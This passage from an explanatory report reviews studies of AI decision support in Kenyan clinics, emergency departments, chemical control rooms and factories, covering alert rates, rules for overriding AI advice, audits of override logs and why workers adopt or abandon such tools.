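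Clinicians also appear to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which any field came back red on its first check fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the comparison group. Some of this drop may reflect better habits, and some may reflect clinicians learning what to write to avoid a red result.

The same doubt affects the main result, because the physicians judged records rather than the visits themselves. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes had a median length of 600 characters, compared with 490 without it. Fuller notes could explain much of the improvement in history-taking, but they are less likely to explain the drop in wrong diagnoses or drugs. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance. Since they did not know which group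 a visit came from, their disagreement adds noise but does not favour the tool.

The study may also have understated the benefit of AI Consult because clinicians from both groups worked side by side. One clinician reported that better notes had a "ripple effect" on colleagues without the tool, and any improvement in those colleagues would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

OpenAI makes the model inside AI Consult, paid for the study, selected the physician panel, and took part in the analysis and writing. Several researchers work for OpenAI and several for Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much these ties could bias the error counts, but an independent team might have chosen different measures or described the results more cautiously.

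The alerts lengthened visits, from a median of 13.0 minutes without AI Consult to 16.4 minutes with it. At 14 visits per treatment error avoided, each avoided error took roughly 48 extra minutes, although the alerts also prevented other kinds of error in that time. A clinic with a long queue might not have the extra time.

AI Consult also interrupted far more often than the other systems in live care. At least a third of visits began with a red result, whereas the breast-screening safety net in Germany showed its alert for fewer than 2% of women in the AI group. A typical Penda clinician saw about 400 patients during the study, and roughly 150 of those visits would have had a pop-up, compared with four pop-ups per clinician at Vanderbilt. Clinicians may have tolerated this because the alerts were often right. They gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of the responses they rated, though they rated only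 one in eight. Some still complained of alert fatigue, and the tenth of clinicians who left the most red alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end. Eleven weeks is too short to tell whether other clinicians would also get worse.

Patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance. Only about four in ten patients answered the follow-up call, and the study was too small to detect a difference of this size. Penda and the health organization PATH later ran the larger randomized trial mentioned in earlier sections. What patients do after a visit is also an unreliable sign of good care, because patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who were not (7.9% against 12.3%).

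Staff filed 12 safety reports, and none involved harm caused by the AI's advice. Two concerned deaths. In the AI group, an infant with fever and low oxygen died after the software produced red alerts recommending oxygen. The death occurred in the first weeks, when red alerts did not always appear on screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain died after the software produced several red results, which shadow mode kept hidden. Shadow mode is a good way to count alerts before anyone has to see them, but a hospital or plant that uses it should decide beforehand what to do if a silent check detects immediate danger.

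### Alarms in a simulated control room

Chemical plant operators work with alarms, sometimes hundreds at once. After explosions at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, US investigators listed frequent false alarms among the problems there. Operators who get advice from an AI therefore have to divide their attention between that advice and the alarms that already interrupt them.

In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (2024), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues in Turin and Dublin tested 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. They divided the participants into four groups. One had paper instructions and alarms that were all white. Another had the same instructions but alarms coloured by priority. The other two had coloured alarms and on-screen instructions, and one of these also received AI suggestions.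 Everyone dealt with a failed pressure controller, then a failed nitrogen supply, and finally a failed temperature controller that set off a flood of alarms.

The AI combined two models. One estimated the state of the plant, identified the fault and selected the relevant steps from the instructions. The other had learned by trial and error in simulation and calculated an exact setting for a control such as a valve. The software showed the exact setting only if it fell within the range the first model recommended. Otherwise it showed just the range. Suggestions could appear before the first alarm, and a button blinked until the operator acknowledged them.

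Participants clearly preferred alarms with priorities. During the flood, the group with white alarms gave a median rating of 1, the lowest possible, for help in telling alarms apart, while the other groups gave 4 or 5. The low rating is unsurprising because the white alarms offered no such help, so behaviour is better evidence. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that people with white alarms found the critical one by trial and error, reacted more slowly and opened more screens than they needed. Adding AI suggestions to the on-screen instructions made no significant difference to the ratings of any support tool.

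*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared participants who had only on-screen instructions with those who also had AI suggestions, 47 people in total. Those with AI reacted sooner, recovered from faults faster, triggered fewer alarms and reported less workload, but they scored lower on questionnaires about how well they understood the situation. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) also warns that operators may understand less of what is happening if they depend too much on the system's guidance.

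Faster recovery with AI did not lead to clearly fewer or milder upsets in the simulated plant overall, perhaps because people without AI usually still had enough time. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) ranks the possible upsets by severity, from impure air in the methanol tank up to a plant shutdown, an imploding tank or an overheated reactor.

The AI helped least during the flood of alarms, when operators most needed help. Accuracy fell and workload rose in the group that had it. The best setting for the reactor's cooling kept swinging up and down, so operators who followed the advice had to make constant, abrupt adjustments while more alarms came in. At that stage a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, but none managed to. Abbas and colleagues suggest that an AI that makes the adjustments itself might help more than one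 that recommends them, though it would no longer be decision support.

Some participants did not notice the suggestions at first, and many forgot to acknowledge them. Others tried to follow both the AI and the full instructions, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. Amazu and colleagues therefore recommend hiding suggestions until an operator asks for them, so that operators rely on their own judgement first.

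This is the opposite of what Penda did, and the researchers did not test it. Penda's on-request version went unused in four out of ten visits, and the clinicians at Vanderbilt rarely acted on messages they had to open themselves. But a clinician who has overlooked a low oxygen reading has no reason to ask for help, whereas an operator responding to an alarm already knows that something is wrong. Advice on request may therefore suit an operator who wants a remedy for a known problem, with interruptions better suited to problems that nobody has noticed.

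These simulations are weak evidence about real plants. Most participants were students with about an hour of training, and none had to stay alert through a night shift. The researchers treated the AI's suggestions as the best possible response, so the experiments cannot show whether operators would catch a bad suggestion.

The same data could also be used to decide when to interrupt. Abbas and colleagues trained a model on process readings, alarm records and operators' actions, and it identified the participants who would lose control during the flood with 95.8% accuracy, often well in advance. Such software could alert a supervisor only when an operator isn't coping. It needs no eye tracker or smartwatch, because plants already record most of the data. But the researchers worked out which of the model's states meant "failure" by looking at who had failed, and they studied only a few dozen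 students. Serious failures are much rarer in a real control room, so most of the alerts there could be false even if the model were just as accurate.

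## Designing the override

After an AI gives a warning or score, a person still has to decide, and workplace rules determine how easily they can override the AI. An inspector may need only one click. A stricter system may require a reason or a colleague's agreement, or allow changes only within limits. Strict rules prevent some bad overrides but also delay good ones, so how strict they should be depends on how often people are right when they override the AI.

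### Four rules and their costs

| Rule | Extra time per override | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free override | None | Delay, and forced obedience to wrong advice | Nobody learns why people depart from the advice |
| Stated reason | Seconds | Careless overrides | A hurried person may pick any reason from the menu |
| Override within limits | None inside the limits | Rare, extreme decisions | A limit can block the right decision in an unusual case |
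| Approval by a second person | Minutes, or longer if nobody is free | One person's mistake | Urgent work waits, and the approver may sign without looking |

A rough estimate for the Penda clinics in Kenya shows how much the time needed for overrides can vary with their design. In the first randomized study of AI Consult, a typical clinician had about 150 visits with a red alert in eleven weeks. In an expert review described below, clinicians fully followed about one red alert in five. If each of the other 120 required a typed reason that took 20 seconds, the typing would take the clinician 40 minutes in total. If each required a three-minute talk with a colleague, the talks would take six hours of the clinician's time and six hours of colleagues' time, plus any wait for a colleague to be free.

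*Marrying math and mind* (Azani, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a review of production-planning systems, describes a laboratory experiment from 2000 in which people could adjust computed sales forecasts. In one version, they were asked each time whether they wanted to make a change, with "no" as the default. In another, they had to give a reason for every change. Both led people to make better use of the forecasts. The experiment predates current AI and did not take place in a factory, but either step would be easy to copy.

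Limits work best when people can see which ones are fixed. Azani and colleagues describe a scheduling algorithm with soft constraints, which planners may adjust, and hard constraints, which they may not. For example, a preferred order of jobs might be a soft constraint, while the capacity of a furnace might be a hard one.

Requiring a second person's approval is the riskiest rule when work is urgent. In the Philadelphia trial of a hard stop on a dangerous drug combination, four patients waited too long for a drug they needed. A hospital could let the doctor go ahead in an emergency and have a colleague review the decision afterwards.

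The approver also needs time to look at each decision. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets most prices, and category managers can override it with larger discounts. A second manager then accepts or rejects these changes in batches of up to thousands of products, according to *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024). This manager checks only whether the overall discount suits the country's business constraints, which would not catch a bad price on a single product.

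Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse the output, stop the system, and stay aware of the danger of over-reliance. The article does not forbid asking users for a reason or a second opinion when they override the system, but a hard stop that nobody on duty could lift would be difficult to reconcile with it.

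An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed this duty. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The original Act put machinery in the same group, but manufacturers should check whether the amended text still does. Software that only grades a product's finish is unlikely to count as high-risk, because the Act's product rules cover safety components and products that themselves need a safety assessment.

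### One thousand red alerts

Clinicians can freely override AI Consult, and the later Kenyan trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, added no incentives to follow its advice. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the clinician's choice unjustified in 71.6%.

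That last number is surprising, since clinicians followed at least part of the advice in three quarters of cases. The table gives the counts from the paper's flow figure, which traces each alert from the quality of the advice to the clinician's response and then to the panel's verdict.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
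| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| **All** | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
| **Clinician's choice justified** | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |

In most of the unjustified choices, clinicians followed only part of the advice. The panel accepted 180 of the 195 decisions to follow the advice fully, but only 86 of the 573 decisions to follow part of it and 18 of the 232 decisions to ignore it. The 71.6% includes 15 unjustified choices in which clinicians fully followed the advice, so it is not the share of overrides that were unjustified. Of the 805 decisions not to follow the advice fully, the panel judged 701 (87%) unjustified.

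Clinicians showed some ability to tell good advice from bad. They ignored 17 of the 42 unsafe or inappropriate recommendations (40%), compared with 206 of the 918 sound ones (22%). But they fully followed about one in five of each kind, and 42 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

The panel may have been too hard on the clinicians. It accepted 180 choices to follow the advice fully, which is exactly the number of sound recommendations that clinicians fully followed. This suggests that the panel's physicians mostly judged a choice by whether the advice was good. If so, they would have counted it as unjustified to order only one of two recommended tests because the patient couldn't afford both, unless the record mentioned the money. Requiring clinicians to give a reason would have captured some of these explanations. An unjustified choice also didn't necessarily harm anyone, and only about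 2% of the trial's patients had a treatment failure.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined the earlier version of AI Consult, which gave advice only on request. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). Clinicians adopted this advice fully in 25 visits and partly in 42. They did not act on it in the other 48, or about four in ten, a share similar to that in the later trial. Follow-up reviews found no patients who had come to harm as a result of the advice.

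Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 22% of the beneficial advice and 58% of the harmful advice. In 118 visits, the AI's advice removed or reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes. In 362 others, the clinician continued with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice.

The comparison is not quite fair, though. When the researchers re-examined the harmful advice they had classed as a major safety concern, they found that most of it consisted of omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician can follow such advice by doing nothing, while helpful advice usually requires a change of plan. The gap may therefore reflect clinicians' reluctance to change plans more than a tendency to accept bad advice. No override rule would catch these shared mistakes, because the clinician and the AI agree.

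### Planners, packers and merchants

Manufacturers were letting people override computed plans long before current AI. A production-planning system calculates what to make, when to make it and which materials to order, and a planner then accepts or changes the plan. Azani and colleagues searched for research since 2000 on how people work with these systems and found only 24 relevant papers, although there are tens of thousands on production planning.

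One of the 24, *An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners* (2008), is old enough to count as historical background. This field study compared planners' decisions with the material plans their system proposed. The study deliberately used a setting where the system's model represented reality adequately, so the planners had no obvious reason to distrust it. They still largely neglected its recommendations, and more so when the planning problem was complex. The study measured how far planners departed from the system's plans, but it did not establish whether their own plans were worse.

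Azani and colleagues list several reasons why planners change a computed plan. Planners may have information that the system lacks, such as a supplier's failure to deliver. They may also be overconfident when their intuition conflicts with the computed plan. The review cites an argument that missing information is the main cause of large adjustments, and that planners could often change the system's settings instead of its final plan. For example, a planner who knows that a supplier always delivers three days late could correct the delivery time once instead of overriding every order.

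Changing the settings too often causes problems. In a laboratory experiment that Azani and colleagues describe, frequent updates to delivery times led to overproduction, excess stock and still more interventions. IESE Insight's *Don't let "planning bullwhip" sting your performance* describes an older case at the Swiss defence supplier Oerlikon Contraves, where on-time delivery was poor at first despite planners' efforts to reschedule orders and update delivery times. The case has no comparison group, so planners may have been responding to the delays rather than causing them.

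Letting people freely override a bad system can also keep it in use. Azani and colleagues mention a company whose managers kept a poor forecasting system because they could overwrite its suggestions. A plant that measures only its final results would not notice that its planners were making up for the system's poor forecasts.

The field studies that measured results after overrides took place outside factories. The oldest was at an American car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool's stocking decisions. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) found that the overrides significantly reduced profitability overall. But merchants outperformed the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and did worse than it on mature and declining ones.

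*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports a similar pattern in a large retailer's forecasts. Managers improved on the model when past data were limited or conditions uncertain, but made forecasts worse when they gave in to pressure from other people in the business. It seems reasonable that people add most where the software has little data to learn from. A factory could apply this by allowing overrides without explanation on a newly launched product and asking for a reason on one it has made for years, though none of these studies tested such a rule.

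Zalando ran two experiments in which it blocked some of its managers' overrides of the pricing algorithm. The first covered 32,000 products in 12 countries. The company identified overrides that it expected to do badly by comparing the predicted profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's price. It blocked a random subset of these overrides, and profits rose. In the second experiment, with 650,000 products in eight countries, it blocked all overrides for a random subset of products. Revenue fell and profits did not change significantly. Managers could only lower prices, so some of the lost revenue may be sales that the discounts would have brought in.

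The average result of the second experiment also hid large differences between overrides. Overrides that the company expected to do well raised profits. Blocking those it expected to do badly seemed to help again, but this time the effect was not statistically significant. The results suggest a compromise between free override and universal approval, in which a second person reviews only the overrides that look worst. However, Huelden and colleagues tested automatic blocking, not review by a second person, and most of them worked for Zalando. A hospital should not copy the blocking, because a wrong prescription is harder to reverse than a mistaken price.

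In the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, software tells workers which box to use and how to pack it. According to *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, an experiment published in 2021, workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time. In slides about the study, Imdahl notes that about three quarters of the changes were to a larger box and that packing took about 50% longer. But some packages may be awkward to pack, which would explain both the change of box and the extra time.

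The Alibaba researchers still let workers change boxes, but they trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the new software or the old. Among the packages the model flagged, the new software reduced the share that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%. This is the best evidence in the group that a company can use its records of overrides to improve the advice.

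### Who sees the log

A useful log contains the advice as it appeared on screen, the person's decision, any reason given, the time and, once known, the right answer. If people make a judgment before seeing the advice, the log should also contain that first answer. Managers, colleagues and software developers may want to see these records, but people may decide differently when they know who will see them.

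In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) tested this with 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. The workers sorted images into categories, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answers. They knew that a personnel specialist would review their results and that the firm would invite 30% of them back at double pay. For one group, the specialist saw only the accuracy of each worker's final answers. For another, the specialist also saw how often the worker had changed an answer after seeing the AI's recommendation.

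Workers whose reliance was visible switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% when it was private. Their accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they were no better at choosing when to switch. Workers in a third group also learned that the specialist knew about their strong record on Upwork, but this reassurance made no difference.

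Their worry had some basis. When Almog rehired some of the workers to rate others, these raters penalized three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their pay depended only on how accurate the person they were paired with would be.

Participants in this study did half-hour jobs for strangers, not factory or clinical work. A nurse who has worked with the same manager for years may care either less or more about one number on a screen. Almog cites another study in which physicians thought that colleagues who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills, so the same fear is plausible in hospitals.

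The experiment also made agreement with the AI visible, whereas an override log highlights disagreement. If managers treat overrides as disobedience, people may follow advice they believe is wrong. Managers in the first AI Consult study already showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved. A sensible precaution, which neither study tested, is to judge people on whether their final decisions were right and to use override rates mainly to improve the software and training.

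Reviewing the log together may make it less like surveillance. Herrmann's *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) uses two case studies to describe ways of organizing AI-supported machine maintenance. Specialists in different roles interpret the AI's output together and refine the rules for improving the system. Herrmann proposes this way of organizing work but does not test whether it makes machines fail less often.

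### A worked audit

An audit has to include advice that people followed as well as advice they overrode. Otherwise it would find bad overrides but miss over-reliance. Suppose an AI recommends approving or rejecting 10,000 parts in a month, and the inspectors follow it on 9,400 and override it on 600. Auditors draw 200 parts at random from each group and examine them with a slower, more reliable method, without knowing what the AI or the inspector decided. The advice turns out to be wrong for 8 of the 200 followed cases (4%) and 70 of the 200 overridden ones (35%). Scaling these shares up to the whole month gives:

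| | Parts | What it tells the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, followed | 9,024 | The system works here, and extra friction would only cost time |
| Right advice, overridden | 390 | Under-reliance: read the reasons, then look at training and at how the advice is displayed |
| Wrong advice, followed | 376 | Over-reliance, or faults that neither could see: test a pause or a better highlight |
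| Wrong advice, overridden | 210 | Inspectors know something the AI doesn't: pass these cases to the developers |

The AI is right on 9,414 parts and the final decision is right on 9,234, so the overrides lower accuracy from 94.1% to 92.3%. Inspectors follow 96% of the right advice (f in the joint-accuracy formula) and override 36% of the wrong advice (o). Based on these figures alone, a manager might abolish overrides.

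That could be an expensive mistake. Suppose every override changed an approval to a rejection, a defective part that reaches a customer costs €50, and scrapping a good part costs €10. The 210 good overrides then save €10,500 and the 390 bad ones waste €3,900. At these costs, overrides save money overall if more than one in six is right. If they had all changed rejections to approvals, each good override would save €10 and each bad one would cost €50, so the company would lose money. An audit should therefore count the two kinds of override separately.

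The estimate of over-reliance is also uncertain because it is based on only eight parts. With a sample of 200, the true number of wrong recommendations that inspectors followed could be from about 160 to 730, which would put o between 22% and 56%. Extra checks should focus mainly on recommendations that people followed, because each sampled part in that group represents 47 others, compared with three among the overrides. A clinic should also sample visits without an alert. The Kenyan panel reviewed only red alerts, so its figures leave out every problem that AI Consult failed to flag.

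## Getting workers and clinicians to use the system

Override rules matter only if people look at the advice. When they have to open the software themselves, its average benefit per case is

average benefit = u × e

The average benefit of a tool across all cases is u × e, where u is the share of cases in which people use the software and e is the average benefit when they do. If a tool saves 20 minutes for each patient whose doctor opens it, and doctors open it for half of their patients, the average saving is ten minutes. If they open it for 30%, the average saving is six minutes, which is harder for a trial to detect. But more use is not always better, because people may sensibly skip cases they can handle alone.

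The evidence on what makes people use these systems is weak. Most of it comes from real workplaces, but none of the studies below randomly assigned people to different ways of introducing a system. Several relied on a few dozen interviews or fewer.

### A tool that doctors stopped opening

SHAKED is a decision support system in the emergency department of Rambam Health Care Campus, a hospital in Haifa, Israel. It combines several language models to analyse patients' data and suggest diagnoses and treatments. *Nature Medicine* published a trial of it in 2026. According to Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, the trial followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had SHAKED.

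Use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks, even though its advice seemed good. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, although a sample of that size can't rule out a true failure rate of about 5%. The researchers found no adverse events. Patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations took 9.4 minutes less with SHAKED, but the difference was not statistically significant.

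The test took place in live work but was probably not randomized. Syfrah (2025) reproduces a registry entry that appears to describe the same project and classifies it as observational. Differences between the two units could therefore have hidden a real benefit or created a false one.

Low use alone does not explain why patients' stays were no shorter. If doctors used SHAKED for about half of their patients, its effect on those patients would be roughly twice the average difference between the units. For length of stay, that difference was zero, so doubling it still gives zero. For consultations, the 9.4-minute difference becomes about 19 minutes. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (July 2026) reported the developers' claim that SHAKED had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for consultations by 25 minutes. The trial lends some support to the consultation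 figure but none to the admission figure. However, the trial and the developers' figures may cover different periods and patients, and the developers' claim is weaker evidence because it has no comparison group.

Yesil also reports that each further hour on shift multiplied the odds of a doctor using SHAKED by 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). If doctors start by using the tool for 60% of patients, the starting odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The table shows how use would fall from there as the shift goes on.

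| Hours later | Odds of use | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.08 | 52% |
| 2 | 0.78 | 44% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 29% |

At the two ends of the confidence interval, use after four hours would be 18% or 42%.

This decline within a shift is separate from the fall in use from 68% to 30% over the four weeks of the study. Each shift starts again at hour zero, so the hourly decline would lower weekly use only if doctors were seeing a growing share of their patients late in a shift. Something else probably changed. Doctors may have lost their initial curiosity, or found that appropriate advice rarely told them anything new.

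Yesil blames fatigue for the drop in use but cites no measure of how tired the doctors were. A doctor six hours into a shift may also have a longer queue, or be finishing with patients whose problems are already clear. The hospital could tell these explanations apart by recording the length of the queue and whether each patient is new. If use falls late in a shift even on quiet nights, fatigue becomes a more likely explanation.

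The odds that doctors used SHAKED were about three times as high for patients with a radiology consultation as for other patients (interval 1.58 to 5.63). If doctors opened it for 40% of other patients, they would open it for about 67% of patients with a radiology consultation. Yesil thinks doctors saved the tool for complex decisions. Alternatively, requesting a scan may give the doctor a specific question to answer, which makes advice easier to use.

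SHAKED's developer, Shahar Shelly, worries that doctors' ability to think without help may weaken, and has since suggested making them complete one step of each decision alone (Tal Shahaf, ynet, 2026, in Hebrew). That step would add friction and might further reduce use of a tool that doctors already skip more often than not.

### Clinics where use grew

The first version of AI Consult, the tool at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, also gave advice only on request, but clinicians came to use it more. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, by Obong'o and colleagues, covers all 258,106 visits to 16 clinics between February and the start of October 2024. The share of visits in which clinicians used the tool rose from 4% to 47%. (The earlier figure of about 60% for this version probably comes from later months.) Clinicians used it in 1,871 visits in February,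 5,156 in May and 20,085 in September. A four-week study at the start would have found hardly any use, and the SHAKED trial may likewise have been too short to show a recovery.

The researchers also asked 42 staff members, in interviews and group discussions, why use grew. Seven clinicians remembered being sceptical or afraid at first, partly because they thought AI might replace them. The paper attributes their change of mind to continued training, support from colleagues and improvements that made the tool easier to use. One clinician had attended more than three training sessions, led first by physicians and then by the IT team.

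Improvements to the software are the least likely of these explanations. Obong'o and colleagues report that nothing in the tool changed during the eight months except one new prompt in September, which clinicians used in only 1% of that month's AI-assisted visits. The popularity of short answers can't explain the growth either, because clinicians could ask for a one-paragraph summary from the beginning, and they relied on it alone in 60% of AI-assisted visits in February and 58% in September. The remaining explanations are training, colleagues' example and growing familiarity. Nobody can say how much each contributed, because every clinic received the training.

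AI Consult may also have saved clinicians more effort than SHAKED did. Thirteen of those interviewed said it reduced the time they spent seeking second opinions, which could mean walking from room to room to find a colleague. Nine thought it lengthened visits. Doctors at a large hospital have more specialists to ask, so they may gain less from such a system. This could help explain why use of the systems moved in opposite directions in Haifa and Nairobi, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

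Clinicians complained about network failures and advice that did not fit local practice. The tool sometimes recommended medicines unavailable in Kenya, and it misidentified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic. Yet clinicians rated only 31% of the responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. A clinician who dislikes a tool may stop opening it, so such ratings are a poor way to learn why people don't use a system.

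Some clinicians used AI Consult only when a case was complex or they wanted to confirm a decision. This can be efficient, but it misses the mistakes clinicians make when they feel confident. Suppose clinicians feel unsure in 470 of 1,000 visits and make mistakes in 30% of those, compared with 10% of the other 530. Using the tool only when unsure would cover 141 of the 194 mistakes and leave 53 unchecked. Obong'o and colleagues suspect that overconfidence kept use down and recommend alternatives to advice that clinicians must request. Penda's next version checked every visit automatically, and managers supported it with an active rollout.

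A second Kenyan tool, AIFYA, helps staff care for newborn babies in rural hospitals. According to *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (2026), staff at four facilities used it for 550 babies, and 92% of users agreed it was useful. The researchers credit human coaching and the tool's ability to work offline. Outside experts rated 75% of its recommendations correct and another 15% partly correct, well below SHAKED's rating, though the two panels may have applied different standards. Doctors did not keep using SHAKED despite its near-perfect rating.

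### Learning when to trust a factory system

At a cardboard factory in Finland, an AI service forecasts conditions in the wastewater plant and recommends how much of each chemical to add. Koskinen, Heikkilä and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Process Control*, interviewed the plant's only two operators before the service arrived and again after a few months of use, along with a production engineer. Because there were so few users, how much they relied on the service mattered more than whether they opened it.

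The operators treated the service's advice as one source of information among several and compared it with their own knowledge. They had good reasons for caution. The chemicals take time to act, so the service's readings lagged behind their effects. Dirt on the sensors and changes in the weather also distorted the readings, and the service did not allow for planned maintenance. After one software update, wrong network addresses affected the recommended values. The operators had to find these problems themselves, sometimes by asking colleagues elsewhere in the factory what had changed.

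The operators could accept a recommendation or reject it with a short reason, but they weren't sure who read the reasons or what happened to them. They were willing to report errors and wanted space to add their own observations. Replying to each reason would be an easy way to show them that writing it was worthwhile. With a notice of planned maintenance beside the recommendation, they would also have known when to doubt it.

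The operators' trust in the service grew over time but was still not complete. Koskinen and colleagues can't tell whether it grew because the service improved or because the operators got used to it. The researchers did not measure how often the operators followed the advice or whether the water became cleaner. More trust would be good only if the recommendations had become more reliable, since the operators' caution probably protected the plant from some bad doses.

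Managers at Tata Steel's plant in IJmuiden, in the Netherlands, described a similar change a few years earlier. *Tata Steel Europe*, a case study by the non-profit Partnership on AI, draws on interviews from 2018 and is now best read as history. The plant had introduced about 15 analytical tools. One warned operators when a steelmaking vessel was about to overflow, and others recommended mixtures of raw materials. The interviewers spoke to executives, plant managers, project managers and data scientists but no operators, so everything the case study reports about operators' trust is second-hand.

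According to the managers, operators at first preferred their own methods but began to trust a model after seeing it give useful warnings. One plant manager made the data scientists spend two days a week in the steel plant so they would develop the models with the operators. The company also put visual displays on tablets and often chose simpler models that it could explain. Choosing simpler models may have reduced accuracy only a little, because the more advanced techniques did not always give better results.

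The managers reported five dollars in benefits for every dollar invested, mainly from using less raw material and wasting less steel. But the figure covers the whole programme and does not show how often operators followed the advice. The company also introduced every tool with these measures, so the managers' explanation for the tools' success is only their informed opinion.

### What operators give in return

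Some systems require information from workers as well as their attention. For *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (2024), Kernan Freire, He and colleagues spent two years testing four assistants at two detergent factories in different European countries. Each production line usually had two operators and could switch between more than 100 products. Managers had noticed large differences in speed between shifts and wanted operators to share what they knew.

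| System | Who tried it | Comments collected |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher playing the part of a voice assistant, heard through a headset, that recorded how operators fixed faults | Operators at a running line | 18 |
| A text chatbot connected to a simulated line | 11 operators and managers, in groups | 55 |
| A phone assistant with live machine data, answers from GPT-3.5 and advice on line speed | Five operators and three managers | 60 |
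| A chatbot using GPT-3.5 to answer from manuals and operators' fault reports | Eight operators and five managers | 118 |

Only the advice on line speed was decision support in the narrow sense. It recommended speeding up, slowing down or changing nothing, with a short reason. The other functions mostly helped operators record problems and find earlier solutions.

Most sessions with the last two systems lasted 15 to 30 minutes, so the 251 comments describe short trials rather than two years of daily use. Many participants expected the assistants to help them solve problems faster, especially new operators, but nobody measured whether they did. One operator estimated that a team loses about half an hour a day on a line to problems that someone has already solved. That comes to 3.5 hours a week, close to a manager's estimate of "a few hours". If these guesses are right, sharing solutions could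 save at most that much time. The actual saving would be smaller, because operators also lose time searching for solutions that nobody has recorded.

Recording solutions takes time too, and the person who does it may not benefit. If an operator spends ten minutes describing a repair that later saves another shift 30 minutes, the factory gains 20 minutes but the operator loses ten. Operators therefore wanted short reports, and one thought an error code and a description would be enough. Managers wanted more detail. An operator said of keeping earlier systems up to date, "It takes so many man-hours, and you just don't have those." About seven years earlier, the factory had also bought tablets for documentation, but staff never adopted them.

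Operators and managers already disagreed before the assistants were introduced. Managers saw operators sitting idle and not sharing their expertise, while some operators said that the line left no time for reports or that they already shared enough. Several complained that management introduced new tools without fully committing to them. Managers also wanted everyone to follow one best practice for setting the machines, but one operator objected that products and conditions varied too much. Kernan Freire and colleagues eventually focused on fixing faults instead of adjusting speed, because everyone could see the benefit.

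Surveillance was the most sensitive subject. One system used cameras to track where operators stood so that it could suggest relevant replies. The software reduced each person to an anonymous stick figure, and factory staff had no access to the data. The workers' council approved, as did all the operators the researchers consulted. Even so, someone covered a camera with a sticker. The researchers took this as a refusal and switched the tracking off, although managers pressed them to repair it. Another operator, however, wanted enough cameras to cover the whole line.

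A council's approval doesn't mean that every worker agrees, and some may not feel safe objecting openly. Kernan Freire and colleagues acknowledge that the council took part only at the start, when many details were still vague. Most operators who worried about privacy would accept data collection if it helped them and managers could not see the results. Tata Steel's managers told Partnership on AI that it was easier to win support for saving raw materials than for a project that used anonymized data about individual workers.

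Practical problems also made the assistants less attractive. Factory noise interfered with speech, and headsets became uncomfortable. Poor network connections sometimes made operators wait 30 seconds for an answer. When a production line has stopped, an operator may prefer to call a colleague.

### Explanations that remain untested

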